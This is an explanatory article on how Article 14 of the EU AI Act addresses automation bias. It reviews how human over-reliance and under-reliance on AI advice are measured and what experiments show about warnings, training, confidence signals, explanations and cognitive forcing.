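# Reducing automation bias: the evidence, and how to test for it under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

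## What Article 14 requires about automation bias, and how over-reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate checking. Psychologists knew of it from aviation long before today's AI, and it can arise wherever a person has to catch a machine's mistakes, such as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked or an official decides an asylum claim that a model has scored. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems and says that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They also find that the drafting history offers little explanation of why the Act names only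 this one.

Article 14's provision on automation bias is one clause long, and somebody now has to turn it into requirements that a company can meet and an assessor can check. A demanding requirement makes sense only if some design feature reliably reduces over-reliance and there is a sound way to measure that effect.

### The duty and its dates

An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as the one on medical devices. It can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas like education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Act divides the duties for these systems between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

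The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or to do both. Under Article 14(4), overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Point (b) adds that they must be enabled to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

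Article 14 contains no test or threshold for any of this. In EU product law, such detail usually comes from a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, and a public authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the unofficial copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 40*). If the cited standard requires only a paragraph in the manual, a provider that includes one will be presumed to comply, unless an authority can show that the standard leaves part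 of Article 14 uncovered. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, went out for public comment in August 2026, according to the catalogue entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards ran late, and the EU moved the date with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Where sectoral safety law already gives equal protection for Annex I products,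 the Commission can limit individual requirements of the Act, including Article 14, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described guidelines on the high-risk requirements as future work. According to the same draft, Commission guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The meaning of "remain aware" is therefore unsettled, and the phrase can be read in at least two ways.

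### Informing overseers, or measures that work

On the narrow reading, the provider need only tell overseers that automation bias exists, in the instructions or in a notice on the screen. The wording gives this reading some support, since point (b) concerns awareness and does not mention how often people follow bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty this way, and they grant that the weak wording may reflect how unsettled the psychology is. A provider might also cite the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, which the European Parliament and Council softened in the Omnibus so that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. But that comparison seems to weaken the provider's case, because the legislators added the disclaimer to Article 4 and did not add one to Article 14.

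Laux and Ruschemeier argue for the demanding reading, that Article 14 requires measures that actually reduce the likelihood of automation bias. Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that everything the provider does under the article should be judged by whether it is effective. On their view, this requirement is meaningless if nobody checks whether an awareness measure worked. Making people aware of a bias is also meant to reduce it, so if the bias still occurs, that can count as evidence that the provider failed, although they acknowledge that its occurrence is hard to prove in court.

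One weakness in this argument is that awareness and behaviour can change independently. A person who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong output at the end of a long shift, and a lighter caseload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier recognise this, and criticise the Act for restricting itself to awareness when other remedies exist. Point (b) alone therefore probably does not impose a duty to reduce over-reliance. That duty has to come from Articles 14(1) and 14(2). Article 14(2) supports it by making preventing or minimising risk the aim of oversight. Read together, the two provisions make the demanding interpretation the better one, but no court has had to choose between interpretations because the duties do not apply yet.

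The demanding reading is difficult to apply in practice because Article 14 places no obligations on deployers, who control many of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list many such causes from the psychological literature, including individual factors like tiredness and conscientiousness, as well as workload, task complexity, training, accountability for outcomes and the social environment at work. The provider controls the system, its interface and its instructions, but little else on the list. The deployer controls most of the rest.

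According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the system's instructions and give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to interpret "necessary" in light of Article 14, so that deployers too must enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. Article 14(3) could bind deployers more directly. Under it, a provider could identify a maximum caseload as an oversight measure for the deployer to implement and put it in the instructions, which the deployer must then follow. It is uncertain how far providers could go with this, because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing such measures.

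Under a standard, a provider can therefore reasonably be held responsible for how people perform with its interface under stated conditions, but hardly for how they perform in an understaffed office it has never seen.

If the law penalises only over-reliance, the easiest way for a provider to comply is to make overseers suspicious of every output, for example by attaching doubts to each one. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of this incentive and point out that it would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseer wrongly overturns. They allow that the legislators may have preferred human error to machine control. Even so, if a test doesn't detect when overseers reject correct outputs, a provider could do well on it by making them too suspicious.

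### Counting the errors

Automation bias causes two kinds of error, a division that the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey also use in their review of the older research. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. A test of a system that only raises alerts has to include cases where the system should have raised an alert and did not, because otherwise it measures only errors of commission.

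The basic measures are two rates, and they have different denominators:

- The over-reliance rate is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person accepts that advice.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the person rejects that advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, defines reliance as appropriate when people accept advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Reliance improves only if people accept wrong advice or reject right advice less often, without an offsetting rise in the other error.

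Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. The overseer accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Because the answers are yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer produces a correct decision. The final decisions are therefore correct in 80 cases (72 right answers accepted and 8 wrong ones rejected). The AI alone would also have been correct in 80, because the overseer corrected eight errors but introduced eight new ones.

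More generally, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate, the share of correct final decisions in a yes-or-no task is

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The overseer improves on the AI only when the errors caught, (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*), outnumber the errors introduced, *a* × *u*. This gets harder as the AI gets better. With the same two rates and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the final decisions would be 87.5% correct, so the overseer would be making things noticeably worse. (People may of course behave differently with a more accurate system; the formula only shows what follows if they do not.)

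Overcorrection can also look like success to anyone who checks only the over-reliance rate. Suppose a stern warning cuts that rate in the original example from 60% to 40% but doubles under-reliance from 10% to 20%. The overseer now catches 12 wrong outputs but spoils 16 right ones, and accuracy drops to 76%.

### Why the unaided baseline matters

The 60% figure may overstate the harm the advice did, because the person might have got some of those cases wrong without any AI. Suppose that, working alone, they would have erred on 6 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong. In a yes-or-no task, their answers in those 6 cases would have matched the AI's. Assuming those 6 are among the 12 wrong outputs the person accepted, only the other 6 errors can be attributed to the advice. The advice therefore misled the person in 6 of the 14 cases they would have got right alone, or 43%.

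Raees and Papangelis lay out the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. These show that the simple over-reliance rate counts both people who start out right but switch to follow wrong advice and people who were wrong from the start and happened to have the AI's agreement. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter set of measures that leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed at the outset. One of these, "relative self-reliance", is, of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer. Here that is 8 out of 14, or 57%. Ten of the 22 studies in the review use the stricter approach and another ten use the simpler one, so there is no settled convention for a standard to adopt.

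To get a baseline for each case, an experimenter has to ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure like this. But deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. If the real product shows its output straight away, a test that asks for a first answer may underestimate over-reliance. The alternative is to give the same cases to a comparable group without the AI. This doesn't change how people normally use the product, but it measures only the average difference between groups and cannot identify which of the 12 errors came from the advice.

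### Agreement rates and trust questionnaires

Both rates require cases where the right answer is known, and these take a lot of work to assemble. The overall agreement rate is easier to obtain, because any deployer could compute it from its logs by counting how often staff accept the system's output. However, very different overseers can have the same agreement rate. The overseer in the example agrees with the AI in 12 + 72 = 84 cases out of 100. So do the two overseers below, each of whom also faces 20 wrong outputs and 80 right ones.

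| Overseer | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 12 | 72 | 84% | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Accepts every wrong output | 20 | 64 | 84% | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Catches most wrong outputs | 4 | 80 | 84% | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

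An agreement rate of 84% is compatible with accuracy anywhere from 64% to 96%. Final accuracy is not enough to measure over-reliance either, because the last overseer in the table approves everything without reading it and scores 80%, the same as the overseer in the example who made an effort.

Trust questionnaires are flawed in a different way, because they measure an attitude. Raees and Papangelis note that people may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. In either case, the rating doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. A questionnaire could establish that overseers have heard of automation bias. That might be enough on the narrow reading of Article 14, but on the demanding reading a questionnaire would at most supplement other evidence.

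The behavioural measures have had little testing in the settings the Act covers. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, often crowd workers, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. The measures can be calculated the same way in a hospital or an immigration office, but there is less reason to think that the results so far would hold there.

For some high-risk uses, it is unclear what counts as a wrong output. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. From ten women and ten men, the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, so the output is unfair by the provider's criterion. But a recruiter may judge the process fair because the numbers are so small, and EU discrimination law does not bind the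 recruiter to the provider's threshold. Whether accepting that shortlist counts as over-reliance depends on whose criterion one uses. A tester would have to choose a criterion before measuring over-reliance, or restrict the test to errors nobody disputes, such as misread qualifications.

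## Whether warnings, training and confidence signals reduce over-reliance

A provider that wants overseers to be aware of automation bias can warn them about it, train them, or display the system's confidence in each output. These measures come closest to the wording of Article 14(4)(b). On the demanding reading of the article, they are worth requiring only if they make people's reliance more appropriate.

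### Attention and the limits of awareness

Parasuraman and Manzey gave a pessimistic answer in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They attribute over-reliance largely to where people direct their attention. An operator usually has several tasks at once, and the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one. The operator therefore checks the machine less, which researchers call complacency. This does no harm until the machine fails and the operator, not having looked at the information that would have revealed the failure, makes an error of omission or commission. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The strength of both depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

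Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured how thoroughly people check an automated aid's diagnoses in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The relevant readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, so the experimenters could log what each person had checked. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair. While the aid was still working properly, these participants had checked an average of 49% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, compared with 89% for those who caught the false diagnosis.

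However, a fifth of the people who ordered the wrong repair followed the advice even though they had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong.

If attention is the main problem, a warning at the start of a shift is a weak remedy because it leaves the competing tasks in place. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They find automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that researchers have studied automation bias mainly in aviation and medicine, with some work in process control, quality control and the military.

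Later work in medicine supports the conclusion about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Part of each drop may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than over-reliance on wrong ones. Still, experience evidently reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

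### Telling people about errors

One older set of experiments suggests that training can reduce automation bias, even if it cannot prevent it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes tests in which students flew simulated flights with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate.

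In the first experiment, knowing that the aid made mistakes did little to reduce over-reliance. Participants followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong directives, an over-reliance rate of 65%, although the correct information was in front of them. On average, they guessed that the aid's directives were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently overestimate how often a system makes mistakes and still follow its wrong directives.

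The second experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published in a journal of aviation psychology, compared three kinds of training among 144 students working alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives and another that they must. They told a third group that they must check too, but also explained that people tend to over-rely on decision aids, described errors of omission and commission, and told them how to avoid both. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

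The group that learned about the bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives on average, an over-reliance rate of 43%. The rate was 55% (3.31 directives) in the group that was only ordered to check and 64% (3.84) in the group that could check but did not have to. The order to check did not reliably reduce over-reliance by itself, and neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had any effect. The group that learned about the bias was also ordered to check, so the explanation of the bias seems to account for the difference between those two groups.

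This is fairly direct support for an awareness measure, but the participants were students tested straight after the training, and even the best group followed more than two in five wrong directives. Skitka compared the groups only on the aid's failures, so the explanation may also have led people to ignore more of its correct directives. The explanation had no effect on omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all conditions. A likely reason is that a directive on the screen gives people a moment to remember the training, whereas nothing on the screen reminds them to look when the aid misses something.

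Kupfer and colleagues tested warnings in hiring, one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. Participants chose among job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those told about possible system errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly than those given only general information. Reminding participants of their own responsibility for the decision did not increase checking. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect that conscientious people both check more and choose better. The evidence that the warning increased checking is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved hiring.

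The result on responsibility is somewhat surprising, because in Skitka's first experiment people who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Perhaps a sentence in the instructions is too weak to change that feeling. The result is at least a reason for a standard not to assume that a notice will work because it sounds sensible. In these experiments, information about how the system or its users go wrong had some effect, but orders to verify and reminders of responsibility had no detectable effect.

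### Experiencing failures, and general AI training

Training can also let people see the system fail. Bahner and colleagues compared this with a warning alone. All their participants heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure they noticed. For the others, the aid worked perfectly throughout.

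In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. This is a large effect, but each group had only about a dozen people. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group missed it, compared with 18% of the other group. By then the warned group had experienced a failure too, which seems to have been more effective than the warning.

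But when the aid gave its false diagnosis, the two groups were about equally likely to follow it. The training had included missed alarms but no false diagnoses, and it had made people watch for faults without making them check diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, which Bahner and colleagues cite, people who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor more closely when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, so a training programme would have to include failures of each main function.

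General training in AI, by contrast, may not involve the failures of the system that people will use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

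Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only the other three cases, the unadjusted gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on those cases was about 29 points.

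After a 20-hour course, these physicians were still susceptible to bad advice, even when they were free to ignore it. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The gap also cannot all be attributed to over-reliance, because the trial had no group without AI to show how many of the flawed cases physicians would have got wrong unaided. The trial is therefore not evidence that general AI training is sufficient, or that it is useless.

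### Disclaimers and confidence signals

On-screen measures can reach people at the moment of decision. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three of them in an experiment with 400 crowd workers, and counted both following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as errors. Each participant answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time.

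One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw the advice without its final answer, so they had to work out the answer from the reasoning. This "implicit answer" condition resembles cognitive forcing.

The rates below follow the stricter approach, which excludes cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice. In the estimation task, participants count as accepting the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, and the advice counts as wrong if it was no better than their own estimate.

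| Condition | LSAT: over-reliance | LSAT: under-reliance | Estimation: over-reliance | Estimation: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

Over-reliance fell in every row, but in most cases people also rejected more of the advice that would have helped them. On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 14, though the increase may be due to chance. These effects roughly cancel out when half the advice is wrong. If the advice were wrong in only 10 of 100 disagreements, the same changes would prevent about two mistaken acceptances and cause nearly 13 mistaken rejections. A measure that seems harmless in an experiment with many errors could therefore do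 harm in a product that makes few.

The one exception was the disclaimer on the LSAT task, where people accepted both helpful and harmful advice less often. Bo and colleagues divide the acceptance rate for helpful advice by the rate for harmful advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). This is weak evidence for a requirement. Neither rate changed significantly on its own, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the estimation task. The researchers also tested twelve such ratios without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one result at this level would not be surprising even if none of the interventions worked. The accuracy of people's final answers did not differ significantly between conditions in either task.

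Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message over time, as they do with repeated false alarms. An overseer who processes dozens of cases a day would reach that point quickly.

The highlighting result is limited evidence about confidence signals in general. The researchers coloured words by the probability the model had assigned to them, using strong red below about 37% and pink below about 61%. But a word can have a low probability because the model could phrase the same answer in many ways, and a high probability even when the model could easily have given a different answer. The researchers had also manipulated the recommendations to get the mix of right and wrong advice they needed. There is therefore little reason to expect more red in the wrong advice than in the right advice, and people who responded to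 the colours may just have become more doubtful about everything. The highlighting group did not become better at judging themselves either, as their confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

Training and fixed warnings apply to the system as a whole, so they can help only by getting people to check more. The experiments with students suggest that training does this for some kinds of error. A confidence signal that varies from case to case could show people where to check, but only if it is lower when the system is wrong.

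A confidence signal can pick out errors better than chance and still lead to worse decisions. The system in the earlier example gives 100 yes-or-no answers and gets 20 of them wrong, so an overseer who accepts everything makes 80 correct decisions. If the screen flags 25 answers as uncertain and the overseer rejects them all, the result depends on how many of the flagged answers are wrong. Flags unrelated to the errors will fall on about 5 wrong answers and 20 right ones, which reduces the number of correct decisions to about 65. If the flags fall on 10 wrong answers and 15 right ones, they catch half of the errors and about a fifth of the right answers, but the overseer still makes only 75 correct decisions. If they fall on 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones, the number rises to 85.

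The same signal would be useful if the overseer treated a flag as a reason to look again. If a second look gave the right answer in 90% of the flagged cases, the overseer would make 87.5 correct decisions on average. Rechecking any 25 cases at random with the same success rate would give 82.5, so the signal adds five more. It would not help the overseer catch the 10 wrong outputs without a flag, and people may examine those even less carefully once they have learned to wait for a warning. A provider can use the system's test data to find out how often flags coincide with errors, but it needs a trial with people to find out what overseers do when a flag appears and when one does not.

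## Whether explanations and forced reflection reduce over-reliance

Unlike a confidence signal, which can only flag a doubtful output, an explanation might give an overseer something to check the output against. For example, when a system highlights the words in a job application that led to a score, an overseer can reject the score if those words are bad reasons for it. Many providers will want to offer explanations anyway, because Article 14(4) also requires that overseers can interpret the output. Whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on whether people use them to check the output or just take them as a sign that the system is competent.

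### Explanations and agreement

Many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but in those that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they have stopped thinking about the answers. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, an experimenter needs people and an AI that are about equally accurate.

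Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and those who passed a screening test did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 LSAT questions. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether it was correct.

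In each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Some saw an explanation for the AI's answer only, and some also saw one for its second choice. An "adaptive" version added the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

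People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI working alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence 89%. Those who also saw highlights supporting the answer scored 88%, and the difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

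This was the net result of two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw the case for the AI's answer accepted more of its advice whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. The size of the rise is uncertain because Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for overall accuracy, but not separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was instead 5% higher than with confidence alone. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and the researchers suggest that participants learned from the feedback to rely on the AI less.

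Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. The researchers coded a sample of participants' own accounts of the task. Of those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% mentioned using them to read faster.

The adaptive version made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. In each review task, 25 of the 50 cases fell below the confidence threshold, and the AI was right in 18 of them. This probably explains the result, since disagreeing more often in such cases helps only if people can work out which seven answers are wrong.

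Explanations that participants liked better did not lead to better decisions. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the adaptive explanations useful when a researcher had picked the highlights, compared with 38% when software had. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A provider's survey showing that users like an explanation would therefore be poor evidence that it reduces over-reliance.

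Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles and also found that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance only slightly on average. The comparisons covered 7,706 participants, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. Because Haag analysed task performance, the small average gain could hide a rise in over-reliance if under-reliance fell at the same time.

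### The cost of checking

An average over many tasks may also include some in which explanations work well. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. They can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to verify the answer. If verifying takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them little reason to check. This would account for the LSAT result, since a reader has to understand the question before judging an argument about it. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

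They tested this with 731 crowd workers in five studies, four of which measured over-reliance. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The first study had 340 participants and used mazes of three sizes. In the small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes, people who saw the path over-relied about as much as people who saw only the answer. In the large mazes (50 by 50), seeing the path reduced over-reliance. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not hard enough. That is plausible, but it means a provider cannot yet use the theory to predict how hard a task must be before an explanation helps.

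The second study gives more direct support. Another 170 people received the same path as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and no less than people who saw no explanation. Both formats gave the same information, so the difference between them probably came from the effort of using it.

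Vasconcelos and colleagues then made errors as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition followed a wrong answer. In a further study of 114 people solving large mazes, over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, 76 people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

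These studies mainly measured over-reliance, so a rise in under-reliance could have offset the gains. In an exploratory analysis of the first study, people who saw the highlighted path through the large mazes were also more accurate overall, which suggests that this did not happen there.

The larger doubt is whether real explanations resemble a path through a maze. The researchers designed theirs so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and a highlighted phrase in a CV can be genuine but irrelevant to the job. The maze results support the narrower claim that an explanation reduces over-reliance if people can use it to verify the answer quickly and if wrong answers visibly fail the check. A hiring system that links each claimed qualification to the line in the CV might meet these conditions for misread qualifications,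 but it would not for predictions of how well the applicant will do the job, because nothing in the file can confirm them.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a trial in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

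Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning gave the right diagnosis more often than those working alone, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and more often than those who saw only the diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five possible diagnoses produced no clear gain over working alone (2.5 points, −4.0 to 9.0), although it contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. Perhaps radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, while the list leaves them most of the diagnostic work.

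But the quality of the advice also differed between the groups. The step-by-step answers were right in 80% of cases, the bare diagnoses in 75%, and the first entry on the list in 65%. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better advice, and the radiologists' higher accuracy does not by itself show that they caught more of GPT-4's errors.

### Making people think before they accept

If people seldom examine explanations, a designer can try to make them do so through cognitive forcing, which has been used in medicine in forms such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowd workers. For each pictured meal, participants were asked to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each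 choice. A simulated AI recommended replacing the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and a wrong one in the rest.

There were three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant decided first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the decision.
- **Wait:** the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

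Two plain designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In another condition, people worked without AI. Each participant worked in two conditions. Each condition had 12 scored meals, three of which came with wrong advice. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the paper's averages but does not appear in the paper.

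| | No AI | Plain explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced the over-reliance rate substantially, from 64% to 48% (*p* = 0.003), but it removed only part of the harm. On the meals with wrong advice, people chose correctly 27% of the time with forcing and 49% of the time without AI. When Buçinca and colleagues measured the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without it, which may be a chance difference. They also found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't support preferring one of them in a standard.

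The main objection to forcing, raised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is that it also makes people accept correct advice less often. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people accepted correct advice, but a reader can calculate it. The advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, and people with plain explanations chose correctly for 8% of those and for 56% of all meals. If *x* is their success rate when the advice was right, then 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × *x* = 56%, so *x* is about 72%. The same calculation gives about 67% for forcing. Choosing correctly in these cases means agreeing with the AI, so under-reliance was about 28% with plain explanations and 33% with forcing.

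This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, and a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. It tentatively supports the objection, although under-reliance rose only about a third as much as over-reliance fell. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs and how serious each kind of mistake is. Under-reliance can also rise much more, as in Bo and colleagues' estimation task, where withholding the AI's final answer nearly tripled it.

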